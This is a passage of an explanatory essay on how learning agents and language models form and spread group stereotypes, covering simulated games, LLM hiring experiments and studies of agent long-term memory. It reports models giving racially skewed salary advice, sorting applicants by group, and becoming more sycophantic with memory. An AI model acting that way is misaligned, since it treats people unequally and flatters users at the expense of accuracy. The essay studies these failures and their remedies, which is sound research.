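| Aware reciprocator | Picks by colour once, watches everybody, then plays only with cooperators | (*k* − 1)*R* + ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S* | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Omniscient | Knows from the start who cooperates | *kR* | 6 | 24 |

The formula for the visual reciprocator counts only the bad partners the player meets before the first good one. The player loses *R* − *S*, or 3 points, to each. The chance of meeting at least one is 1/2, the chance of meeting at least two is 1/4, and so on. Over eight rounds these chances add up to an average of just under one bad partner, so the player loses about 3 of the possible 24 points on average.

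Players that attend to others' conduct earn more, and their advantage grows when players meet more often. The aware reciprocator earns 75% of the maximum over two rounds and 94% over eight, while the visual unconditional player earns 50% in both cases.

These figures change if colour is a good guide to who cooperates. Suppose 90% of purple players cooperate and everyone looking for a partner picks purple. Over eight rounds, the visual unconditional policy now earns 21.6 points and the aware one 23.7. Watching everyone's conduct therefore adds only about 2 points, down from 10.5. A learner gains little from this harder skill and may never acquire it.

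### The boat race

To see what learning programs would do, the researchers, most of them at DeepMind, turned the game into a simple video game. Six players stand on a river bank and score points by reaching apples in the river and on the far side. Each boat needs two rowers, who can each paddle or flail. The boat moves quickly if both paddle. Flailing moves it slowly whatever the partner does, and anyone who paddles beside a flailer loses points. Paddling therefore counts as cooperating, and flailing as defecting.

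Every player is purple or teal. Each also has a badge, a pattern of four dark or white squares that identifies it for one game and changes in the next. A learner that remembers badges can return to a good partner or avoid a bad one. Colour is easier to use because it covers more of the screen and keeps its meaning from game to game.

Each learner trained among 20 bots, programs whose behaviour no longer changed. There were 11 communities of bots, one for each value of *n* from 0 to 10:

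| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | *n* | 10 − *n* |
| Teal | 10 − *n* | *n* |

Every community had ten purple bots and ten teal ones, and half of all the bots cooperated. Only the link between colour and cooperation varied, set by *n*, the number of purple bots that cooperated. At *n* = 5, colour did not help predict whether a bot would cooperate. At *n* = 8, eight purple bots cooperated but only two teal ones did, and at *n* = 0 or 10, colour predicted cooperation perfectly. The researchers trained 176 learners, one for each combination of two colours, 11 communities, two game lengths (two or eight races) and four program designs. Two of the designs had a memory for earlier events in the game.

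They then tested every learner for 50 games among bots it had never met, in a community where a bot's colour did not predict its behaviour. A learner that chose purple partners during training may have been following an accurate rule, but any preference for a colour in the test was left over from training.

To measure the preference, the researchers counted how often a learner shared a boat with purple cooperators (PC), purple defectors (PD), teal cooperators (TC) and teal defectors (TD). The discrimination index is

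*D* = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

The first two terms measure how much a learner sorts partners by colour, and the last two measure how much it sorts them by conduct. For example, a learner that rows with 22 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors, 5 teal cooperators and 3 teal defectors has an index of 17 + 17 − 2 − 2 = 30. If it had instead rowed with 20 teal cooperators and 5 purple defectors, with the other two counts unchanged, its index would be −30. A player who chooses at random nearly always scores between −10 and 10, and a player who chooses only by colour nearly always scores between 28 and 48.

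These were the average scores in the test:

| Memory | Races per game | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only learners with memory relied on colour less by the end of a game than at the start. Longer games also reduced discrimination, even in the first race, when no player had yet seen how anyone rowed. This is probably because a poor first choice matters less when seven more races follow, so training put less pressure on learners to base that choice on colour.

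Scores varied widely around the averages. Learners from the most biased communities scored close to what a player choosing only by colour would score. Those from the community with no link between colour and conduct chose slightly more by conduct. This variation supports the researchers' explanation, since the programs and the game were the same and only the community differed.

Discrimination rose roughly in step with the strength of the link between colour and conduct, which went against the theory. A player who maximises reward should exploit even a weak link fully, so discrimination should have jumped as soon as a link became detectable. The researchers suggest that learners hedged because each game included only five of the 20 bots, so a weak link often failed to hold in a given game. If so, even partly reducing the bias in a training community is worthwhile.

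The other surprise was how badly learners with memory did. They had all the information they needed to behave like the aware reciprocator, and the table of payoffs shows why they should have, but none came close. They behaved more like the visual unconditional player, the least attentive of the four. A system that can judge individuals evidently won't always learn to do so if it can already earn most of the reward by using a group label.

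### Expectations that change behaviour

The bots in the boat race rowed the same way whatever the learner expected of them, but people often adapt to expectations. In behavioural confirmation, people or agents come to act as others expect, which makes the expectation look correct. In an experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder, each male student divided stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks with a female student he couldn't see. Some of the men believed their partner was another man. These men gave their partners more of the masculine tasks, and in the next round those women took on more masculine tasks themselves.

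Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, looked for the same process in a simulated economy. Its traders gather wood and stone. A skilled chopper succeeds 75% of the time at chopping and 25% at mining, and these rates are reversed for a skilled miner. A third kind of trader specialises in building houses. To sell, a trader offers two units of wood or stone to a market, a separate learning program that has to guess which material is on offer. If it guesses right, the sale goes through and both sides gain a point; if not, there is no sale and the market loses a point.

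In a real market, the buyer would ask rather than guess. The guess represents situations where people must decide how to deal with a stranger before they know anything about that person's abilities.

The market identifies each trader by a 16-digit code of zeros and ones. Traders can't see any codes, not even their own. They can see only what they own, and they learn from which sales succeed. A trader that conforms to a stereotype in this simulation therefore does so without any information that it belongs to a group.

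#### When codes reveal nothing about skill

In the first simulation, the codes had no connection to skill, so the market had to learn about each trader separately. In a population of 300, its guesses matched the traders' skills 95% of the time, and the traders mostly gathered and sold what they were good at. The market took longer to learn about larger populations. This baseline rules out the simplest explanation for what came next, that the market could not tell so many individuals apart.

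#### When a group label tracks skill

In the second simulation, three digits of the code served as a group label. In a "miner" group, half the traders were skilled miners, a quarter were choppers and a quarter were builders. The remaining digits still identified every individual, so the market could in principle have done as well as before.

The market learned the label first, because three digits are quicker to learn than hundreds of codes. Excluding builders, miners in this group outnumber choppers by two to one, and the market scores higher by treating them all as miners than by guessing in proportion. If it always guesses "stone", it is right two times in three and gains an average of a third of a point per offer. If it guessed "stone" only two thirds of the time, it would be right five times in nine and gain an average of a ninth of a point.

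A rough calculation shows how this affects a chopper with the miner label. Gathering two units of wood takes it 2.7 turns on average, and two units of stone take 8. If a failed sale costs only the turn, and houses and purchases are left out, a completed sale takes this long:

| How often the market guesses "stone" | Turns per sale of wood | Turns per sale of stone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
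| 80% | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| 95% | 22.7 | 9.1 |

The chopper earns more by sticking to wood as long as the market guesses "stone" less than about 85% of the time. Above that, it earns more by mining, although it is three times worse at mining than at chopping. When it switches, the market sees another trader from the miner group selling stone, so its guess is now correct and the chopper no longer provides evidence against it.

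Simulated traders with the less common skill in their group gathered the material they were good at about 21 percentage points less often than traders in the first simulation, and offered it for sale about 11 points less often. Both rates rose slightly for traders with the more common skill. In small populations, the market still classified most traders with the less common skill correctly, but in a population of 600 it treated almost all of them according to their label.

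#### When the original difference is gone

The third simulation continued from the second. Gelpí and colleagues replaced the traders a fifth at a time with untrained newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their labels. After five rounds, none of the original traders remained, and the "miner" group had no more miners than choppers. The researchers then replaced the market as well.

The stereotype grew stronger with every replacement. Newcomers met a market that predicted their group would supply stone, and they earned more by supplying it. The new market started with no predictions, but it learned from traders who had adapted to the old one, so it came to make the same predictions, even about traders it had never encountered.

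The researchers staggered the replacements, so newcomers always learned alongside somebody who had adapted to the convention. The stereotype lasted because one generation's behaviour became the next generation's evidence. Replacing all the traders and the market at once would probably have ended the stereotype, because it would have recreated the conditions of the first simulation, in which the market learned to judge individuals.

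The convention also lowered average earnings. In the second simulation, traders with the common skill earned more than in the first, but those with the less common skill earned much less, so the average fell slightly. By the end of the third, the average was clearly lower, presumably because the label was now wrong for more of the traders. A stereotype can thus survive among learners that pursue only their own reward, even when it leaves them worse off on average. No single trader can change this, because one that acts on its real skill fails to sell.

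### People in the same roles

Gelpí and colleagues then recruited 447 adults online and analysed the results of about 424. Roughly half played a trader and half played the market. Each interacted with behaviour recorded from the third simulation rather than with another participant. The recordings came from before the replacements, after two of them, or after all five.

All the people who played traders had the less common skill in their group. When the recorded market wrongly predicted that they would offer the other material, their odds of offering the one they were good at were less than a tenth of the odds for people it predicted correctly. The gap widened over the 200 turns. This is good evidence that people conform to a false expectation when they are rewarded for it, although they had been told that a sale required matching the market's prediction.

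Players in the market saw aliens in three body colours, each with its own pixelated name tag, and guessed what each one had brought. They guessed mostly by colour, and did so more as the game went on. People who thought a skill was more common in a group also relied more on the group when guessing.

This half of the experiment is weaker evidence of a bias towards stereotypes. Each participant had only 150 turns to learn about 300 aliens, so they can have seen most of them no more than once or twice. Someone who ignored the name tags and went by colour was making the best use of the available information. The result from the simulated market is more striking because the agents had enough time to learn about individuals and still used the label.

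Participants also filled in questionnaires about their social attitudes. Neither a preference for hierarchy between groups nor a tendency to defend the existing social order made a meaningful difference to how much they stereotyped. People who scored higher on a scale of concern for social justice distinguished less between common and uncommon specialists, but only because they made more mistakes about the common ones. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that stereotypes can persist without biased motives. That is a fair conclusion about this game, but it can't be extended to motives in general, because participants had no history with purple aliens and so no reason to favour or resent them.

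### Language models that hire

The simulated players and traders began with random settings and learned over many turns. A language model learns much faster within a single conversation because it can use what the conversation already contains. Several researchers have tested whether these models also develop group preferences of their own.

The idea behind the closest test comes from psychology. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, proposed that people can come to see differences between identical groups because they stop trying alternatives too soon. Suppose an agent at the delivery company hires one dispatcher from each of two groups, and everyone has a 90% chance of doing well. From then on, it always hires from the group with the better record. There is an 18% chance that exactly one of the first two dispatchers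 fails (9% for each group). That dispatcher's group then has a success rate of zero, and the other group's rate can never fall that low because it already includes a success. The agent therefore never hires from the lower-rated group again, so it never makes the hires that could correct its mistake.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had already used with people. The model advises the mayor of an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds it fills a job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, by choosing among four applicants from the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It then learns whether the person it chose succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

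The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, according to how competent and how warm people expect the worker to be. Their stratification index measures how narrowly each group ends up within these types:

index = 2 − average over the groups of [−Σ *p* log₂ *p*]

Here *p* is the share of a group's jobs that are of a given type. The index is 0 if every group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, and 2 if each group holds jobs of only one type. Random hiring usually gives an index above 0 too, because 40 jobs rarely divide evenly.

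| Who filled the jobs | Index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The index would be 1.39 if each group had 85% of its jobs in one type and the rest in one other type. If the first doctor happened to be a Tufa and did well, the model tended to choose a Tufa for the next doctor too. Each success was evidence that Tufas make good doctors, but not that they make better doctors than the other groups, whom the model had hardly tried.

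The bias came from early results within each run, not from a prior bias about the invented names. A prior bias would have produced similar assignments every time, but the group that became doctors in one run often got a different job in the next. The researchers also found no systematic sorting when they gave the models single vacancies with no history.

Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on a standard test of familiar stereotypes tended to do worse in this game, so passing such a test does little to predict what a model will do after 40 rounds of feedback. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and it is unknown whether the trend has continued.

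#### Is the game fair to the models?

With a 90% success rate, a model has little reason to try anyone new. Since all applicants are equally good, every way of filling the jobs has the same expected score of 36 out of 40, so sorting by group doesn't lower it. With a 10% success rate, failures led the models to try other groups and sort considerably less, though most still sorted more than random choice would. GPT-4o was the most even-handed at that rate. When Wu and colleagues instead used success rates that GPT-4o judged realistic for each job, between 6% and 87%, its index rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned step by step.

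In another version, each group really was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90% depending on the match. Two models then had to name the best group for each type, and they were right 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the models' fixation on early results, but the task was also very hard. With 16 combinations of group and job type, 80 rounds allow five trials of each, too few to reliably tell 90% from 75%. The result does show that the models' sorting was not evidence of insight into real differences.

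Extra information about individuals made a bigger difference. In a version about resettling refugees, the models assigned people from little-known indigenous ethnic groups of Central Asia to cities, and again sorted them by ethnicity. The average index fell by 0.70 when the models were also given each person's age and education, and by 0.42 when they were given hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. Relevant facts seem to give a model another way to explain successes and failures. Claude and Gemini still sorted people noticeably by ethnicity.

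#### Reputations of individuals

Guo and Xu (2025) report in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* that stereotypes form when language-model agents work together. Their agents received jobs at random, succeeded 80% of the time, talked to one another and then judged which agents suited which roles. Within a run, they came to link particular agents with particular jobs. The links were stronger when another model acted as boss and assigned the work.

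But these agents were identified by number and did not belong to groups. Deciding that "person 3" makes a good janitor is an unfounded judgement about an individual, whereas a stereotype in the usual sense would extend that judgement to others who resemble person 3. With a boss, the judgement may even be justified, since an agent that kept receiving the same job had more experience of it. The study is therefore evidence that agents form lasting reputations from noise, but it doesn't test whether they sort by group.

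When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with names, ages and descriptions of people's looks, the same people got the same jobs in run after run, whereas with numbers the pattern changed each time and averaged out. Repeating a task many times can therefore help separate a bias the model already had from one it formed during the task.

### From coloured players to racial groups

No experiment in this line of work used Black and white people, or names that suggest either group, so the case for applying the results to race rests on an analogy. Race, like colour in the boat race, is often easy to perceive or to guess from a proxy, while a person's reliability takes time to discover. An agent that hires, lends or picks business partners, and learns from the results, faces much the same problem as the simulated players. If race correlates with the outcome in its early experience, or seems to, the agent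 has an incentive to use race as a shortcut.

The simulations show that certain conditions are sufficient to produce group bias, but they can't show how much of the racial bias in any society arises this way. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call statistical discrimination "almost certainly a factor" in societal discrimination, but say the size of its contribution is unknown. All of the simulations also leave out several things that matter a great deal to race.

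These experiments leave out history. In the boat race and the market, the researchers decided at the outset which group would be linked to which behaviour. Nobody had enslaved the teal players' ancestors or kept them out of good schools. The hiring game began with no such link, so the outcome was arbitrary, and Tufas might be doctors in one run and janitors in the next. In real racial inequality, broadly the same groups lose out at one employer after another and from one decade to the next, which chance alone would not produce. Learning from experience therefore better explains how an existing disadvantage persists and grows than how it began.

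The simulation also left out power and hostility. Wood and stone sold for the same price, so the labels didn't put the "miner" or "chopper" group at a disadvantage to the other. The main losers were individuals in both groups whose skills didn't fit their label. A racial stereotype more often steers a whole group towards worse-paid work, and others may profit from keeping it there. Gelpí and colleagues acknowledge that real divisions of labour are often unequal, but they didn't simulate that inequality. The learners also couldn't resent a group, so none would have kept avoiding one even when it reduced their earnings, as Becker's employers did.

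Some of these omissions make the simulations too optimistic, and others make them too pessimistic. Adding a hostile history would probably make the bias worse. But real employers see qualifications and references, and Wu and colleagues found that relevant facts of this kind reduce sorting. People can also notice a convention and organise against it or pass a law, which a simulated trader that knows only its own stock of wood and stone cannot do.

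The most worrying possibility for language models, which nobody has tested directly, is that an agent's own experience would appear to confirm a bias it learned in pretraining. The invented groups in the hiring game were meant to be free of associations, but real names have them. A model that starts with a slight preference for white-sounding names would choose more of those applicants in the early rounds. Most of them would do well, as most of the applicants it passed over would have, and the model would then have a record of successes that seemed to justify its preference.

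## How an agent's memory keeps and spreads bias

The models in Wu and colleagues' hiring game became biased within one conversation because it contained a record of their earlier choices. The next conversation starts without that record unless the agent has long-term memory. Through that memory, something a user said in March can affect a decision in June, even though the model has had no training in between.

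### From a remark to a salary

When an agent has long-term memory, its software stores the text of an exchange or a summary of it. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the stored items that most resemble the request and copies them into the model's context. The model acts on both the request and the retrieved text, and the software may save the result for later retrieval.

Suppose a manager at the delivery company asks its agent to fix a spreadsheet of late deliveries and adds, "Half of these are down to our last diversity hire, who can't plan a route." The agent fixes the spreadsheet, and its memory software saves the note "User has had problems with underqualified diversity hires in dispatch." The note is already worse than the remark because it turns one employee into several.

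Three months later the manager asks what starting salary to offer a new dispatcher called Jamal, who has six years' experience. The software turns the request into a list of numbers, as an embedding does for a word, and compares it with the lists for its stored notes. The note about diversity hires matches closely because both concern hiring in dispatch, so the software places it above the request. The model then continues a text that mentions underqualified diversity hires just before a Black-sounding name, which makes a lower figure more probable. It suggests $46,000 instead of $48,000. If the software saves that answer too, the next salary recommendation may start from the lower figure.

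The model's weights stay the same throughout, unlike those of a chatbot that developers retrain on users' conversations. Deleting both notes would therefore restore the original recommendation, apart from random variation. Another company using the same model would have kept getting the original recommendation. The notes have no effect unless the software retrieves them, so a question about tyre pressure would probably get the usual answer.

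Memory seems to make models more inclined to go along with their users, although a model could still ignore the note. *Recalling Too Well* tested three memory systems on science questions and found sycophancy (agreeing with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy) two to four times as often as when the model just had the chat history. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, even though the stored memories were true and the users meant no harm. These results are about users' beliefs in general rather than race, but they may also apply to a user's view of "diversity hires."

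### What an assistant chooses to keep

Users rarely decide what goes into an agent's memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of people who had donated their data. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no phrase, such as "remember" or "note that", asking ChatGPT to save something.

OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, including race, unless the user asks. Yet in a study of ChatGPT memories from 65 people, about 7% of the memories contained data that European privacy law specially protects, such as ethnic origin or health. More than half of the people had at least one such memory. These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Health was the most common sensitive subject, so the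 study is better evidence that the policy fails in general than that ChatGPT often records race.

An assistant can also store a guess about a user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "memory bias" for an inference, such as "likely low income", that an agent draws once and carries into every later interaction. The person may have no way to correct the inference, because it was never in an official record. An agent that guessed a user's race from dialect could keep that guess too.

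### A hundred turns with a prejudiced user

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested something close to the manager's story on a large scale. They gave six language models a long-term memory and had a simulated user ask each one 100 questions from a standard academic test. Another model, GPT-5-nano, added a prejudiced aside to some of the questions but kept them answerable. Each aside was a complaint about a bad experience, patronising concern for a group, or a stereotype presented as a statistic.

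For race, the instructions called for a story in which a project failed because a Black or Hispanic employee lacked basic skills. The story had to hint that the employee was hired to fill a quota, and to include competent white or Asian colleagues as a contrast. The researchers compared runs with asides in 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the turns.

The study used three memory systems. Mem0 retrieves stored text by similarity, LangMem organises memories into clusters, and Letta moves text in and out of the model's context, much as an operating system moves data between disk and working memory.

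After every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the agent on decisions. Their benchmark has 3,776 scenarios in nine areas, including race, gender, age, religion and income. In the 420 scenarios about race, the agent has to give a worker's salary percentile. Versions of the same scenario differ only in whether the worker is white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. The agent could consult its memory during a test but could not add to it, so the tests did not affect later turns.

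#### Measuring the spread

The researchers measured how far apart a model's average scores for different groups were:

spread = √[average over the groups of (group's score − mean of the groups' scores)²]

They call this "generalized bias variance", although it is a standard deviation because it includes the square root. Suppose a model gives white workers an average score of 62, Black workers 58, and Asian and Hispanic workers 60 each. The mean is 60, and the differences from it are 2, −2, 0 and 0. Their squares average (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2, so the spread is √2, or about 1.41. A model that gave every group the same average score would have a spread of 0.

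If the white and Black scores changed places, the spread would still be 1.41. It therefore measures how unequal the scores are but not which group loses. Ma and colleagues chose it so that they would not have to assume in advance which groups are privileged. The drawback is visible in the salary scores the models gave before the conversations began, here with the spread worked out for each:

| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Spread |
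|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48.2 | 54.1 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.1 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 48.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-3 | 50.8 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 59.0 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 56.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 46.4 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 2.7 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini have almost the same spread in scores, but GPT-5-mini scored Black workers highest and Gemini scored them lowest. All the models except GPT-5-mini scored both Black and Hispanic workers below white and Asian workers. These differences are the study's most direct evidence of racial bias, and memory did not cause them.

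#### How much the bias grew

The main results average the spread over all nine areas, so they are not specific to race. With asides in 30% of turns, the average spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 using Mem0 rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns, an increase of nearly 80% from its starting average of about 7.2. The rise was only 2.31 points with LangMem and 1.72 with Letta.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash barely changed even when prejudiced asides were frequent. Ma and colleagues conclude that closed models resist bias better than open-weight ones, probably because their makers train them more strictly for safety, but the evidence is mixed. With LangMem, the closed model Claude-Haiku-3's score rose by 2.43 points, slightly more than that of the open-weight DeepSeek. The open-weight Llama-3.2-3B was among the most resistant models. The researchers suggest that such a small model is worse at picking up cues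 from its context, including the user's prejudice.

A small rise also doesn't make a model fair. Claude-Haiku-3's spread grew by less than a point with two of the three memory systems, but the model had the largest racial gap of any model before the user had said anything.

Retrieval may explain why bias keeps growing even though the proportion of prejudiced asides stays the same. The store will contain about six asides after 20 turns and about 24 after 80. If the nine kinds of prejudice come up equally often, probably no more than one of the first six will be about race, but two or three of the 24 will be. Since the software looks for the closest match, a fuller store makes it more likely to find a relevant aside when someone asks about a Black worker's pay. Logging what the software retrieves for each decision would test this explanation.

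#### From one prejudice to another

In another experiment, the simulated user expressed only one kind of prejudice, and the researchers tested the agent in all nine areas. When the prejudice and the test concerned different areas, the spread increased in 70.19% of cases. If the asides had affected other areas only at random, it would have increased in about half, so prejudice seems to carry over from one area to another, but far from always.

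After a user had described poor people as unreliable, agents often penalised racial minorities more in hiring tasks. A filter that looked only for remarks about race would miss the user's description because it didn't mention race.

Prejudice about age, by contrast, often reduced the other biases. Ma and colleagues think this is because the asides about age stressed speed and efficiency, which drew the model's attention away from traits such as religion. The new memories may instead have displaced others that would have done more harm.

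The experiment shows that memory can carry prejudice from casual conversation into a decision about somebody else, but not how often this happens at work. One model wrote all the asides from a list of stereotypes, and few real users would complain about minorities in three messages out of ten. An agent shared by a whole office, though, might collect remarks from several people. Most of the six models were small versions or old, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

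#### Tagging the memories

Ma and colleagues first tried giving the model a fixed instruction to ignore stereotypes and judge people on merit. With LangMem, this reduced the growth in the spread by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude, partly because the instruction could make a model overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups, which also widens the spread.

Their second remedy works on individual memories. A separate model with no memory of its own audits each one for bias. If it finds any, it attaches a tag that names the type of bias and whom it favours, and sometimes adds advice on how to correct for it. In the delivery company's case, the tag might warn that the note about diversity hires treats one person's failure as typical of a racial group. The note itself stays in the store. (The paper's abstract has the auditor tag memories as they are saved, whereas the description of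 the method has it inspect them after retrieval.)

The table gives the increase in the average spread over 80 turns, with asides in 30% of them:

| Model and memory system | No remedy | Llama-3.2-3B as auditor | DeepSeek-V3.1 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
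| Claude-Haiku-3, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With DeepSeek as the auditor, tagging cut the growth by 43% to 55%. The small Llama model was an unreliable auditor, and tagging with it made things slightly worse in three of the six cases. Llama was also the hardest model to prejudice. Both results may have occurred because it overlooked the asides.

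The researchers think tagging works because it turns implicit bias into explicit bias, which safety training has already taught models to resist. That fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that human feedback reduced overt bias but not covert bias. But tagging only halves the growth in bias and doesn't reduce the bias a model starts with, so DeepSeek with Mem0 would still rise from about 7.2 to 9.8.

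### When the memory is about the user

The manager's note was about other people. Assistants more often store facts about the person they are talking to, and those facts can change the help that person gets.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding designed for people. One question asks how Kevin is most likely to feel when he gets an unexpected promotion, and the right answer is joy. Who is asking should make no difference, and the researchers removed questions where reviewers thought it might. They then added a profile of the user to the model's instructions, as an assistant's memory feature might. Each profile had an advantaged version and a disadvantaged one. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models:

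| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Adding any profile lowered Claude's accuracy by far more than the gap between the two kinds of user, so much of the harm may come from irrelevant information distracting the model. Still, the stronger models tended to do worse for disadvantaged users. In a smaller comparison, the gap also appeared when software retrieved only the three most relevant sentences of a profile, which is closer to how long-term memory works.

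These gaps can't be attributed to race, because the profiles also differed in wealth, education and connections. One pair contrasts a white male historian who has an endowed chair and inherited wealth with a Black woman who teaches part-time and sells plasma to pay for library loans. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 81 profiles covering every combination of race, gender, age and religion.

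Race on its own had weak and inconsistent effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.4 percentage points more accurate for Asian users than for white ones. Two smaller models were slightly less accurate for Black users, but the differences could easily be due to chance. One of those two did better for Black users than for white ones when recommending how to handle a difficult emotion. Religion sometimes mattered more. Mistral Large was 6.1 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones.

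The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on about 500 pairs of answers to favour correct answers that treated the user's profile as irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and in Qwen-3-1.7B the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

#### Advice about money

Identity had clearer effects on salary advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) had four models suggest an opening salary demand for junior and senior jobs in Denver. The user's message stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and the researchers repeated each request 30 times. They compared the suggestions for every pair of identities of the same kind, and 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference. Six in ten of the comparisons were between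 ethnic groups, so the figure mostly, but not entirely, concerns ethnicity. By contrast, telling the models to take on one of these identities made almost no difference to their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

The researchers then combined the identities with the highest average suggestions into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. A large gap was to be expected because the researchers had chosen these identities for their extreme results. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap was due to ethnicity.

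None of these models had a memory, and the users stated their identity in the request. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that memory makes the problem worse because an assistant can collect these details over months, so the user doesn't have to mention them when asking about salary. That is plausible, but a stored fact may not have the same effect as one the user has just typed.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this for race in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They placed a short memory note above requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Some notes stated the user's race and gender, such as "User is a Black male", while others gave only a name, such as Tyrone. They also used dialect and past conversations as cues, and tested three models, including GPT-5.2.

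Notes with names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Notes that stated race often produced a difference, but its size and direction varied. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals of race led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and also found larger gaps when a prompt stated a user's identity than when it only hinted at it. A saved note of someone's race is therefore riskier than a saved name, but nobody can predict from these results whom it will hurt.

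*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday decisions in which models showed significant implicit bias when given personas that varied in race, gender identity or politics. The atlas shows that bias can affect many kinds of decisions beyond salary and legal advice. Because it includes only scenarios where bias appeared, it doesn't measure how common bias is across such decisions.

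### When the memory is of past decisions

An agent can also remember what its user chose, or what it decided itself. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built a hiring agent that remembered which candidates a simulated recruiter had shortlisted. They measured bias by gender, not race. The agent used its memory to rewrite the recruiter's requests, and 60.5% of the rewritten requests mentioned a preference for men or women.

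In one test, the researchers gave the agent ten men and ten women to rank. They calculated each gender's share of prominence in the lists, giving more weight to higher positions. Women's share was 48% before the agent reordered the lists and 60% after it did so using its memory of a recruiter who had favoured women. Removing explicit signs of gender from the memories and applications reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, since words such as "actress" remained. Names, neighbourhoods and colleges could preserve a recruiter's racial preferences in the same way, though this experiment did not test that.

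An agent's own earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. Companies often save money by having a model judge many items in one conversation, where it can see its previous answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested for this influence in 12 models that reviewed code, moderated comments or judged whether meals were healthy. Each model judged the same items either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were either 90% "yes" or 90% "no".

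Earlier verdicts shifted later ones in the same direction by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as strong for items the model was unsure about, and a run of "no" had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes". Five earlier verdicts had as much influence as 50. Temkit could not classify 7% of the replies, and if those had all gone against the pattern, the effect would have almost disappeared.

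Temkit did not measure race, and a tendency towards "no" would affect whoever came next. That tendency could still produce a racial difference if applications arrived in an order related to race. If the delivery company's agent worked through them by postcode, a few weak applications from a mostly Black neighbourhood would lower the chances of the good ones that followed, and borderline candidates would be affected most.

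Temkit recommends judging each item in a fresh conversation. That may not be enough for an agent with long-term memory, because the software could retrieve the earlier rejections and put them back into the context. The company would also have to stop the software from retrieving verdicts on other applicants.

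## How bias passes between people, agents and later models

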